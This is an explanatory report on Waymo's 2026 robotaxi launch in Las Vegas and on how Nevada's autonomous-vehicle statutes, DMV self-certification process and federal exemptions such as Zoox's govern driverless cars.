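# Nevada's autonomous-vehicle rules and Waymo's 2026 launch in Las Vegas

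## Waymo's Las Vegas service and the agencies that oversee it

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026. A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driving it. It was Waymo's first service in Nevada and needed approval from two state agencies. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (the Nevada DMV) regulates the vehicle and its driving technology, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (the Authority) regulates companies that carry passengers in driverless cars. Clark County, the City of Las Vegas and Harry Reid International Airport have more limited roles, and the federal government regulates how manufacturers build the cars.

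### The service at launch

Waymo opened to the public by invitation. It planned to start with a few dozen vehicles and add more over time, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Carscoops' *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers That Don't Need* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 people had already expressed interest. Five weeks later, on October 21, Waymo was still admitting people in stages and promised to "gradually welcome more riders over time before opening to everyone".

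The cars ran from Boulder Junction in the south up the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from Spring Valley across to Winchester. Waymo puts the area at 24 square miles. *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* (Zoltek, 2026) gives "24 miles", evidently the same figure with "square" left out. The area includes most of the big casino resorts but not downtown, since Fremont Street, the old casino district, is more than two miles north of Sahara.

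Most of the fleet consists of the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds from its Mix minivan. The rest are Jaguar I-Pace cars, which Waymo has used in its older markets. The Ojai carries the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's name for its combined sensors, computers and software, and the I-Pace carries the fifth, according to the local television station KTNV. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, called this the first Waymo fleet made up mainly of Ojais, which is doubtful because Carscoops reported the same mix in Denver and San Diego, where service had opened earlier that month. Ojais were still scarce. Before the Las Vegas launch, AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* put the number in Waymo's whole commercial fleet at about 300.

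Neither Reuters nor Carscoops gave a fare in its launch coverage, and Waymo quoted none in its October notice about the city.

Reports also differ on how many cities Waymo had reached. Herger counted 16 metropolitan areas, while Loupia (2026), in *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*, called Las Vegas the fifteenth city. Waymo's own count supports fifteen. Earlier in September, the company counted 14 cities in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), including those three, and Las Vegas came next. Herger may have defined the areas differently, since a metropolitan area need not match what Waymo calls a city.

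### From the announcement to December 2026

On November 3, 2025, Waymo announced that it would carry riders in Las Vegas "beginning next summer" (Waymo, 2025). It committed to serving the Strip and said it was working toward serving the airport. It based part of its case on safety, calling Nevada the sixth most dangerous state to drive in, attributing 43% of the state's collisions to Las Vegas, and describing its own cars as five times safer than human drivers. Waymo had no driverless service in Las Vegas at the time, so that comparison relied on data from elsewhere. Its fuller analysis, published in September 2026, covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but none in Las Vegas. It finds 82% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark.

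In November 2025, Waymo still needed approval from both the Nevada DMV and the state transportation authority, according to a spokesperson cited in Hawkins's *Waymo's robotaxis are coming to three new cities*. Its cars were already on local roads, with people Waymo calls specialists behind the wheel to take over from the software if needed. Secret Las Vegas, a local website, reported sightings on the Strip, Interstate 15 and Paradise Road. Waymo's Franklin Trujillo said in Self Driving Cars 360's *Waymo prepares to launch self-driving cars in Las Vegas* that the cars were mapping the city while the company studied how dense pedestrian traffic was and which intersections were unlike any it had encountered before.

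Waymo took the specialists out of its Las Vegas cars in July. Waymo (2026) announced on July 8 that it would "soon" drive without them in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, at first for employees only. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported the same day that driverless rides had already begun in Las Vegas and would follow in the other three cities in the coming weeks. By either account, Waymo ran driverless cars in Las Vegas for less than ten weeks before opening the service to the public.

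On August 13, before the Authority's August 20 permit vote, Waymo (2026) announced a partnership with the Las Vegas Raiders football team and Allegiant Stadium that included a dedicated pickup and drop-off area. The public launch came a month later, about a week before the end of summer, the promised season.

Waymo has since grown more slowly in Las Vegas than in some of its other new markets. Existing riders gained access to the airport on October 21, but the service area was still 24 square miles. A week earlier Waymo had opened its app to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but not in Las Vegas. On October 27 it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five other metropolitan areas, about ten times the size of the Las Vegas zone. In November Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars kept running on city streets. The October terms, a compact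 zone and a limited but growing group of riders, are the best guide to the service in early December 2026. Waymo may have admitted many more people since then, and it is unclear whether anyone with the app can now hail a car.

Waymo's competition in Las Vegas has grown quickly. Reuters reported that when Waymo arrived, Amazon's Zoox was the only company selling robotaxi rides to the public in the city, and it had been charging for only a month. Loupia noted that Nevada had also recently authorized Tesla and Uber to deploy several thousand more robotaxis. Broderick (2026) reported on December 2, in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, that Hyundai-owned Motional was now carrying Uber customers in the city with no one at the wheel.

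### Automated driving and the SAE levels

In engineering and legal terms, the Waymo Driver is an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving. Cruise control holds a car's speed, but a person still steers, watches the road and decides how to respond to a cyclist. An automated driving system does all of this itself while it is switched on.

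SAE International, a professional body of engineers, publishes the usual six-level scale for classifying driving automation in its J3016 standard.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
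| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road and be ready to correct the car at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could, and deals with its own failures | Nothing while the system is driving |

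Only levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A level 2 car may appear to drive itself for an hour at a time, but the person is still the driver because they have to notice when something goes wrong.

For a robotaxi, the important difference is between levels 3 and 4. If a sensor fails, a level 3 system can alert the person in the driver's seat and expect that person to take the wheel. A level 4 system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, meaning a reasonably safe state such as a full stop out of the way of traffic. A car with nobody in the driver's seat therefore has to be at least level 4, and Nevada law reserves the term "fully autonomous vehicle" for levels 4 and 5.

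Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system works. Every level 4 system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and conditions its makers designed it for. Waymo's cars are level 4. Their domain may include streets outside the 24 square miles Waymo serves in Las Vegas, and it also covers conditions such as weather.

A car's level on the scale describes what its makers designed the system to do, regardless of who is in the car. The test cars on Paradise Road were therefore already level 4 vehicles, with a specialist aboard as a precaution. The level doesn't measure driving skill, and a level 4 car can drive badly. A regulator who knows only the level knows who is responsible for the driving but very little about how well the car drives.

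### The state and local bodies

The Nevada DMV regulates the vehicle and its automated driving system under chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes. Hoodline's *Waymo Bringing Robotaxis To Las Vegas Next Summer* (2025) notes that the DMV relies on self-certification. The company states that its vehicle meets the legal requirements, and no state examiner road-tests it first. Under chapter 706B, the Authority regulates the company that sells the rides, so meeting the DMV's requirements does not by itself allow Waymo to charge passengers.

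Local government is harder to follow because people use "Las Vegas" to mean an area much larger than the City of Las Vegas. The city's southern limit on the Strip is Sahara Avenue. Most of the famous resorts are south of it in Paradise and Winchester, which are unincorporated towns with names and boundaries but no city government of their own. Clark County governs them directly, as it does Spring Valley. A ride from the Bellagio to Allegiant Stadium, for example, is entirely outside the city.

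This makes some of the publicity a little misleading. Carscoops quoted a statement in which Mayor Shelley Berkley welcomed the launch as bringing the technology "directly to our municipal streets". But the published service area ends at Sahara Avenue, roughly where the city's streets begin. At launch, the county was the local government for nearly all of the service area, perhaps all of it. The city's share will grow if Waymo extends north toward Fremont Street.

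Harry Reid International Airport is also in Paradise. The county owns it and runs it through its Department of Aviation. The department is listed separately here because airport operators manage their own terminals and pickup areas, so permission to drive on the surrounding roads does not determine where a robotaxi may stop for passengers at the airport.

### Federal rules for the car, state rules for the road

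The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, is above all of these. By long custom, the federal government regulates the design of vehicles and the states regulate their use. NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. The agency also investigates defects and can order recalls. States register vehicles, license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law bars states from enforcing a different one. Nevada could not require its own type of brake on the Ojai, but it can decide whether the Ojai may carry paying passengers on the Strip.

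Zoox needed federal, state and local approval before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, and regulators wrote most of the federal standards decades ago on the assumption that a human would be driving. Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that NHTSA cleared the design for paid service on July 30, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas since 2025 and began paid service in August. Waymo did not need the federal clearance because its cars have a steering wheel and pedals.

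Critics of the clearance included Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who told the Associated Press that Zoox had offered "lots of promises" with no data behind them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, responded to more general worries by describing the agency as a "cop on the beat" that acts quickly when it sees unsafe behavior.

Kurdock's complaint reflects a real difficulty in dividing oversight between federal and state agencies. For an ordinary taxi, the federal government regulates the car and the state regulates the driver, but in a robotaxi the driver is part of the car. NHTSA has dealt with bad driving by these systems mostly after the fact, through investigations and recalls when robotaxis passed school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. States still decide whether to allow a particular company's cars on the road, and in Nevada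 the DMV and the Authority make that decision.

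## How Nevada law came to define a car that needs no driver

The Nevada Legislature first authorized self-driving cars in 2011, with a definition that listed the equipment inside them, and rewrote that definition in 2013 at the urging of carmakers. Not until 2017 did it settle whether a company could run a commercial service with nobody in the car. That year it also added the term "fully autonomous vehicle" to state law.

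### The 2011 law and Google's test license

The 2011 law, Assembly Bill 511, combined parking privileges for electric cars with rules for self-driving ones. The Assembly passed it 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, according to the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011), and the governor signed it on June 16.

Google's lobbyist, David Goldwater, presented the self-driving half of the bill to the Assembly's transportation committee. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011), Goldwater asked members to imagine calling a car by phone, having it arrive "without anybody in it", and then releasing it to fetch someone else, much like the robotaxi service Waymo opened in Las Vegas fifteen years later. Earlier that afternoon, he had spoken for two taxi companies, which favored "a highly regulated, safe transportation industry". The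 argument for the bill was mainly that a state with a law in place before the technology was ready might attract engineers and factories. When a member asked whether anyone had committed to developing the cars in Nevada, Goldwater made no promise. Nobody testified against the bill. ABC News' *Google Self-Driving Car License Approved in Nevada* (2012) called Google "instrumental in pushing through" the legislation.

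Nevada law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" and does so "without the active intervention of a human operator" (quoted in Blackman, *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law*, 2012). Sensors included cameras, lasers and radar. Artificial intelligence meant using computers "to enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

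This wording was both too narrow and too broad. Because of the "and", a car that navigated by laser and a stored map, without satellite positioning, arguably fell outside it. The term "artificial intelligence" excluded very little, since even cruise control mimics human behavior in a small way. Whether a car qualified therefore depended mostly on "active intervention", which the Legislature did not define.

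The law left the details to the Nevada DMV, which had to write rules on what a car must be able to do, insurance, minimum safety standards and testing. The department had to confine testing to specified areas and could add any other requirement it thought necessary. It also had to create a driver's license endorsement for people who used the cars.

The DMV's rules, *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles, 2012), took effect on March 1, 2012. They narrowed the broad definition by excluding driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. A car counted as autonomous only if it could do all the mechanical work of driving without a person's "active control or continuous monitoring". Whoever switched the system on was the operator, and the driver under traffic law, even if they were outside the car. The rules also allowed a car to operate with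 nobody aboard if its certificate covered it. By contrast, a separate 2011 law on texting deemed a person in a lawfully self-driving car "not to be operating a motor vehicle", as Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society reported (Stanford CIS, 2011).

Testing had stricter terms. An applicant had to show 10,000 miles of autonomous driving, demonstrate the technology to the DMV, and normally keep two trained people in the car, one of them positioned to take over. Google met these terms in May 2012 and received the first U.S. license to test self-driving cars under such a law. Officials had watched its Toyota Prius drive on the Strip and in Carson City, and a DMV committee had then reviewed the company's safety plans, employee training and accident reporting, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Nevada DMV Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Testing License to Google* (2012).

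IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* reports that the Nevada test did not cover rain or roundabouts, so the state relied on Google's written assurances that the cars could handle them. The cars did not then operate in snow, ice or dense fog. The Prius received license plate AU-001 on May 4, but Google seems to have made little use of it. Waymo, which grew out of the same Google project, was back before Nevada legislators five years later.

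### The carmakers' bill of 2013

Senate Bill 313, sponsored by Senator Moises Denis, passed with one vote against it across both chambers and took effect on July 1, 2013. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted Nevada to match newer laws in California and Florida, and its representatives explained why at a hearing that March, recorded in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013).

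The new definition no longer mentioned artificial intelligence, sensors or satellite positioning, and depended instead on what the car could do. An autonomous vehicle was now any vehicle with "autonomous technology", meaning technology able to drive it "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 482A.025* (2014) closely follows the DMV's list of excluded driver-assistance systems, but adds that the exclusion ends if those systems, alone or together, let the car drive without a person controlling or monitoring it.

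The 2013 statute required the human operator in a test to sit where they could take immediate control, to monitor the car, and to be able to take over in an emergency. The 2012 rules had let the DMV approve other arrangements, but the statute did not, so a test with an empty driver's seat became unlawful. For both testing and everyday operation, the car needed an accessible switch for the system, a visual indicator that the system was on, a way to alert the operator to a failure, and the ability to obey traffic law.

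The carmakers also worried about other people modifying their products. Alfredo Alonso, who spoke for the Alliance, wanted to stop amateurs from building autonomous cars "in their garages", and the Legislature required $5 million in insurance or other security before testing. It also protected a car's original manufacturer from liability for defects that a third party introduced when converting it. Alonso's example was a Prius that someone had modified to drive itself, the kind of car Google was testing. Goldwater, again representing Google, told the committee that the company had not finished its legal analysis and took no position on the bill.

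### What the 2017 law changed

The 2013 rule on where the operator must sit applied only to testing, and it was unclear what it meant for a commercial service. Steven Hill, director of the Governor's Office of Economic Development, raised the problem at a March 2017 hearing, recorded in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017). Hill believed that Nevada already allowed driverless operation for personal use, but the original law had focused on individual owners, and there were "questions" about commercial use.

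Hill's office proposed Assembly Bill 69 to remove the doubt. Governor Brian Sandoval signed it on June 16, 2017, and it took effect immediately. The law created the permit that a network company such as Waymo needs to carry paying passengers.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) replaced the term "autonomous technology" with "automated driving system," as defined in SAE J3016. Cory Hunt, Hill's colleague, compared the standard to a building code because the industry already knew it and the DMV could adopt later editions by regulation. Until the DMV does so, the law uses the September 30, 2016, edition.

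The current definitions appear in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2025), which lists no amendment to them after 2017:

- An **autonomous vehicle** is a motor vehicle "equipped with an automated driving system" that is designed to function at "level 3, 4 or 5 pursuant to SAE J3016".
- A **fully autonomous vehicle** is one with a system "designed to function at a level of driving automation" of 4 or 5.
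- A **minimal risk condition** is the "reasonably safe state" that a car without a human driver reaches after a system failure leaves it "unable to perform the dynamic driving task". A complete stop is the statute's one example.

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering and braking. Choosing a destination is not part of it.

NRS 482A.200 then deals with other laws that assume a human driver. No motor vehicle or traffic law "shall be construed to require a human driver to operate a fully autonomous vehicle" while its automated driving system is operating it. When engaged, the system is "deemed to fulfill any physical acts" otherwise required of a human driver, except those that "by their nature can have no application to such a system". If a law requires a driver to signal before turning, for example, the system satisfies it by signaling. Hunt explained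 that without this section, legislators would have had to add "or automated driving system" wherever the statutes mention a driver.

The section replaced the old license endorsement, which made little sense for a car that needed no driver. Hill had told the committee about a nearly blind man riding in a fully autonomous car in Austin, Texas, and Hunt pointed out that such a passenger might be unable to get a license.

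### Three cars under the current definitions

A level 2 car that steers and controls its speed on Interstate 15 while its owner watches the road is not an autonomous vehicle in Nevada, however well it drives, because the definition starts at level 3. The owner is subject to the same traffic law as any other driver. The definition depends on what the system is "designed" to do, so the manufacturer's account of its own design matters a good deal. A company that describes its system as level 2 has a strong argument that chapter 482A does not apply.

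A level 3 car that may hand control back to a human is an autonomous vehicle but not a fully autonomous one. It needs a switch, an indicator and an alert, and a human operator must sit where they can take "immediate manual control". In 2017 the Legislature dropped the 2013 duty to monitor the car, since a level 3 system watches the road itself. The two rules are awkward together because an operator who has stopped watching traffic must still be able to take over at once. Under the 2017 definition of "driver", the person who engaged the system remains the driver.

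Waymo's level 4 cars are fully autonomous vehicles. NRS 482A.070 allows them to run with nobody aboard if they can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. The Ojai's steering wheel does not change this. A passenger who starts the ride does not become the driver, because the 2017 act excludes a "natural person" who engages the system in a fully autonomous vehicle from the definition of driver, unless that person owns the car. The exclusion does not apply to Waymo because a company is not a natural person.

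Hunt told the Assembly committee that if the automated driving system fails, the car must not simply brake in the middle of the road but must pull over and stop safely. The statute requires only a "reasonably safe state" and mentions a complete stop without saying where, so a company could argue that stopping in a traffic lane on the Strip was reasonable in the circumstances. Hunt also gave the example of a car not designed for rain that has to pull over when rain starts. But the statutory duty arises when the automated driving system fails, and a system that is working in weather it wasn't designed for has arguably not failed.

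NRS 482A.080 has an odder gap. It bars testing or operation "with a human operator" unless the car can comply with traffic law, but its permission for driverless cars refers only to the paragraph on the minimal risk condition. Read literally, it requires a Waymo to be able to obey traffic law only if it has a specialist aboard. This is probably a drafting slip, since in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2017), Hunt described the bill as requiring certification that any fully autonomous vehicle could operate within all the state's traffic laws.

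### The limit on DMV rules

When the Legislature opened the roads to driverless cars, it also reduced the DMV's power over them. The 2011 law said the department "shall" adopt regulations. Legislators changed "shall" to "may" and required that any regulations be consistent with chapter 482A and not "impose additional requirements upon the operation and testing of autonomous vehicles". They also deleted the DMV's duties to set minimum safety standards and to restrict testing to certain areas, along with its general power to add whatever it thought necessary.

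The DMV may still require certification that a car or its system meets the chapter's requirements, and it may license the facilities that certify cars. It may also make rules on plates, registration, and driver licensing and training, provided they do not unreasonably impede testing or operation. Regulations must wait at least 180 days after adoption to take effect. Hunt described this delay as a grace period that would let companies file new forms without suspending service.

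If several crashes in 2012 had led the DMV to want driverless cars off the Strip during heavy rain, it could have relied on its power to set safety standards. Today such a rule would very likely count as an additional requirement, and the department would have to ask the Legislature to change the law.

Hunt told senators that the bill "scaled back" the department's authority, including some existing safety standards. The argument was that in 2011 Nevada had not understood the technology well and had written rules on matters that belonged to the federal government. But Hunt acknowledged that federal regulators had not adopted any standards specific to autonomous vehicles. The state was therefore giving up powers before such standards existed, although federal officials could already investigate defects and order recalls.

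### Support and opposition in 2017

Industry backed the bill heavily. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Vehicles in Nevada Roll Forward With New Legislation* lists General Motors, the carmakers' alliance, and a coalition of Waymo, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo as supporters. At the 25-minute Senate hearing, representatives of Waymo, General Motors, the state's truckers and its car dealers spoke in support, and nobody spoke against the bill. Two days later the full Senate passed it 21 to 0.

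Hill's arguments were about safety, mobility and jobs. Hill said that human drivers caused more than 90 percent of crashes and that Nevada had lost its early lead to other states. Hill conceded that the technology might eventually eliminate driving jobs, but hoped that new businesses would help offset the loss.

In March, Assembly member Ozzie Fumo asked whom a family could sue if a driverless car hit them while avoiding a child. Hill thought it would be a product liability case against the company responsible for the technology. The Nevada Justice Association, which represents trial lawyers, had proposed treating the manufacturer as automatically negligent when no driver was at the wheel, but chapter 482A contains no such rule. Justin Watkins, another Assembly member, objected that the bill authorized level 5 cars before any existed, and called this regulating "in the dark". Hill replied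 that such a car would still have to meet every legal condition before anyone could use it.

Michael Sprinkle asked how Nevada would know that a company's certification was accurate if most testing took place in other states. Jude Hurin of the DMV answered that the department collected reports of crashes and citations from test cars in Nevada, but no technical data. He doubted that the department would know what to do with such data. It relied on companies to explain their backup systems before it licensed them. Hurin described no independent check on the certifications. The Assembly passed the bill in June, 36 to 6.

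In April 2025 the Senate voted 14 to 7 for Senate Bill 395, which would have again required a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles, according to Plural Policy (2025). Autonomous vehicle and driverless trucking associations opposed it. The statute, as revised in April 2026, still has the 2017 wording and makes no exception for heavy vehicles.

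## The motor vehicle department's certificates for testing and operation

Before a self-driving car may use a Nevada highway, a company must certify to the Nevada DMV that the car meets the requirements of chapter 482A. The department has separate procedures for testing and everyday operation, and it issues a certificate of compliance at the end of each. In both procedures, the department reviews paperwork but does not give the car a driving test. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a set of slides for state legislators, states that the department "does not test or certify vehicles prior to testing".

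### The testing certificate and red plates

A company that wants to test cars completes the Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024). The company lists each car by vehicle identification number and attaches proof that it has ordinary liability insurance. It also attaches proof of the $5 million in insurance or other security that testing requires. The fee is $100 for the company and $20.50 for each new car.

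An agent of the company then initials a page of statements and signs it under penalty of perjury. The agent certifies that every car on the list can comply with Nevada's motor vehicle and traffic laws and has either a federal certification label or a federal exemption. If a car needs a human operator, the agent also certifies that it has the switch, indicator and alert required by chapter 482A. If a car is fully autonomous, the agent certifies that it can reach a minimal risk condition when its automated driving system fails. The form has no space for test results or a description of the car's operational design domain.

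DMV staff review the application and supporting documents, and the company makes any corrections. Once staff accept the application, processing takes seven to ten business days. The company then receives a testing certificate, a pair of red license plates for each car, and a card that looks like a vehicle registration but is not one. Under the DMV's regulations in chapter 482A of the Nevada Administrative Code, a company need not register a car it uses only for testing. The testing certificate must stay in the car, where a police officer can examine it even if nobody is aboard.

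### The operating certificate

For everyday operation, a company files a different packet, the Autonomous Vehicle Certification Registry. The manufacturer, the developer of the automated driving system, or a DMV-licensed independent certification facility can certify the car. Waymo can therefore certify the Ojai without Zeekr.

Certification covers a make, model and year, according to the Nevada DMV's *Register a Vehicle*, so a company can add identical cars to its fleet without certifying each one. If it installs the same system in a different model, it has to file again. The DMV charges no fee and requires no bond. The department issues the certificate of compliance for operations once it is satisfied with the packet.

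The owner must then register each car, much as any other owner would. The DMV requires proof of insurance and can request information about the automated driving system, including whether a person can switch the car to manual control. The regulations provide no special plate for a car in everyday operation, so it presumably gets an ordinary one.

EVMagz reported that Tesla had submitted its operations packet and received a certificate of compliance but still needed the Authority's permit to charge for rides.

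In Nevada's regulations, a "certificate of compliance" is a document that the company or a certification facility submits to the DMV, while on the DMV's own pages it is something the department issues. Both descriptions fit the procedure, because the company vouches for the car and the state then issues a document acknowledging that. But a reader who sees only that Nevada has "certified" a robotaxi could easily be misled into thinking that a state engineer had examined it.

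The independent facilities must meet requirements that do not apply to a manufacturer or developer certifying its own car for operation. A facility must certify that it has the necessary expertise, post a $500,000 bond or cash deposit, and keep its certification records in Nevada for inspection. Before licensing a facility, the DMV may visit it and require a demonstration of how it will certify vehicles.

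Neither the statute nor the regulations define "testing". A company that carries its own employees across Las Vegas in a driverless car to see how the software performs is fairly clearly running a test. If it offers free rides to the public and studies the results, it could still describe the program as a test, though the cars are also providing a service. That argument becomes much harder to sustain once passengers pay, because testing plates authorize "solely the testing" of the car or its system.

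### When Waymo obtained its certificates

Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published the dates of Waymo's certificates. The DMV keeps filings about testing and operation confidential unless the company consents to their release or a court orders it, so the public record gives only rough limits on those dates.

Waymo would have needed a testing certificate by November 2025 if its cars on local roads were already driving themselves, even with specialists at the wheel. Secret Las Vegas listed the operations certificate among the approvals Waymo still had to obtain before launch. When employees began riding in driverless cars in July 2026, either certificate could have covered the rides, since Nevada allows a fully autonomous car to be empty during testing as well as operation. Waymo should have had its operations certificate by September 14, when it opened the service to the public.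 It needed certification for both the Ojai and the Jaguar I-Pace, whether it applied in one packet or two.

Testing seems to have continued almost until the launch. In *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*, Herger (2026) posted footage from September 5 of a Waymo with a safety driver and what Herger called a special plate for autonomous cars. The plate was probably a red testing plate. If so, Waymo still had at least one car in the testing program nine days before the public opening and two months after its first driverless rides in the city.

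### What a driverless car must be able to do

In the Nevada Legislature's current text, NRS 482A.070(2) allows a fully autonomous vehicle to run with nobody aboard if it "satisfies the requirements of paragraph (b) of subsection 2 of NRS 482A.080", which contains the minimal risk requirement.

NRS 482A.070(2) incorporates only paragraph (b) of NRS 482A.080(2), which contains the minimal risk requirement and does not mention an operator. The phrase "with a human operator" is in the opening clause of NRS 482A.080(2), which the cross-reference does not include.

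The cross-reference omits the opening clause's requirement that a car be able to obey traffic law. The DMV's form fills this gap for test cars, because the agent must certify that every listed car, driverless or not, has this ability. A company could object that the form adds a requirement to the statute, which the 2017 law forbids the DMV to do by regulation. But a robotaxi company would be in an odd position making this objection, because it would have to argue that its cars need not be able to obey the law.

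The minimal risk requirement concerns whether a vehicle can reach a reasonably safe state, and it sets no limit on how long the vehicle may stay there. If a Waymo loses its main computer and a backup steers it into a hotel driveway and stops, the car has clearly reached such a state. A car that pulls safely to the curb but cannot move again until a technician arrives an hour later probably also meets the requirement. It is more doubtful whether a car meets it if the car can stop only when a remote worker notices the fault and sends a command, since the statute requires the vehicle itself to be "capable" of reaching that state.

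Suppose instead that the system works as designed but misjudges a gap and turns across the path of a motorcycle. Nothing has failed in the statutory sense, so the minimal risk requirement does not apply. The car must still be "capable of operating in compliance" with traffic law, but Chapter 482A sets no acceptable error rate. The company could cite a million lawful left turns, and the chapter doesn't specify whether one bad turn, or fifty, would show that the car lacked the capability its maker had certified.

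Federal regulators were more specific when they allowed Zoox to give demonstration rides in 2025. In a letter to the company, NHTSA (2025) barred its cars from operating in heavy rain or in winds above 25 miles per hour. Zoox also had to keep staff available to reach any car, and it had to report each time a car stopped in a travel lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. Nevada's minimal risk requirement imposes none of these conditions.

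### Zoox and the federal label

To be registered in Nevada, an autonomous vehicle must also have "affixed to it a label pursuant to 49 C.F.R. § 567.4" (NRS 482A.080(1)). On this federal label, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards in force when it was built (Federal Register, 2005). Nevada thus relies on a second self-certification, this one under federal law.

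Nevada's statute requires the manufacturer's certification label but does not direct the DMV to check whether the certification is correct. Zoox self-certified its car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in June 2022, InsideEVs reported. NHTSA later investigated, and its inspection report listed "multiple noncompliances" with the federal standards. The car would still have met Nevada's condition with its original label.

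In August 2025 NHTSA closed its investigation and exempted Zoox's existing cars for demonstrations, with no fares allowed. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the cars met all the federal standards. The certification label must include that statement, so Nevada probably could not have registered the cars without it. Zoox could still use the testing procedure, because test cars need no registration and the DMV accepts a federal exemption in place of the label on its form. It is unclear which Nevada certificate Zoox used for its free rides, or which plates the cars carried.

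The commercial exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, and lasts two years. NHTSA (2026) excused the car from parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes. An exempted car has a modified label, on which the manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal standards "except for" those it lists by number and title (eCFR, *Part 555—Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*). The label otherwise follows the usual federal rules, so a newly exempted Zoox appears to satisfy Nevada's registration condition.

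According to the DMV's slides, cars certified for operation "need to comply with all federal motor vehicle safety standards", which an exempted Zoox does not do. This condition is stricter than the statute, which requires only the label and should prevail over a slide.

Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reported that the exemption cleared the way for Zoox to convert its demonstration fleet of 105 cars to paid service. But two weeks before the exemption took effect, the federal regulation still covered only vehicles built on or after an exemption's effective date. According to Smart Cities Dive, NHTSA said it would also authorize its administrator to exempt certain cars already built, which may be how the demonstration cars qualify. The regulation caps sales at 2,500 cars in any 12 months, and Axios gives a total of 5,000 over two years. Funk and O'Neil's figure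 of 2,500 for the whole period seems to be the annual cap.

The federal exemption also brings continuing supervision. NHTSA will issue "operational authorizations" for Zoox and may expand them as the technology matures. Baker Donelson, a law firm, says a manufacturer can start under an initial authorization and request changes later. Waymo's cars needed no exemption, so this arrangement does not cover them. Zoox therefore faces more federal supervision of its operations because its car lacks manual controls, even though Waymo's Ojai depends just as completely on its software when the driver's seat is empty.

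### The debate over self-certification

Few people have publicly defended or attacked the DMV's certificates in particular. Most of the debate is about the wider approach, which Nevada shares with the federal government.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, calls the federal approach "balanced", with "strong enforcement oversight while we create performance requirements". Discussing network company permits, Kristopher Sanchez, director of the Nevada Department of Business and Industry, praised the state's framework as "a clear process for innovation while maintaining regulatory oversight". He also supported reviewing the rules as companies expand.

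There is also a practical case for Nevada's approach, since the DMV has no accepted test to give. A short drive reveals little about how a car will handle rare events, and Google's 2012 test in Nevada left out rain and roundabouts. Requiring engineering data might not help much either, since the DMV's Jude Hurin doubted in 2017 that the department would know what to do with it. Self-certification at least makes the company that knows the system best responsible for it, and a knowingly false filing carries penalties.

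Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, thinks regulators are moving too fast. She told Axios that there was "no evidence yet that they're safe", referring to autonomous vehicles in general. Waymo would dispute that, and its crash figures from other cities are evidence in its favor. But Nevada does not require a company to provide such figures before it certifies a car, so a developer with a far worse record, or hardly any, could sign the same form.

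The federal label does not fill this gap. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA acknowledged that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. Federal standards cover how quickly the brakes stop a car, for example, but not whether the software brakes when it should. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that the ruling would make it easier for Tesla to certify its driverless Cybercab.

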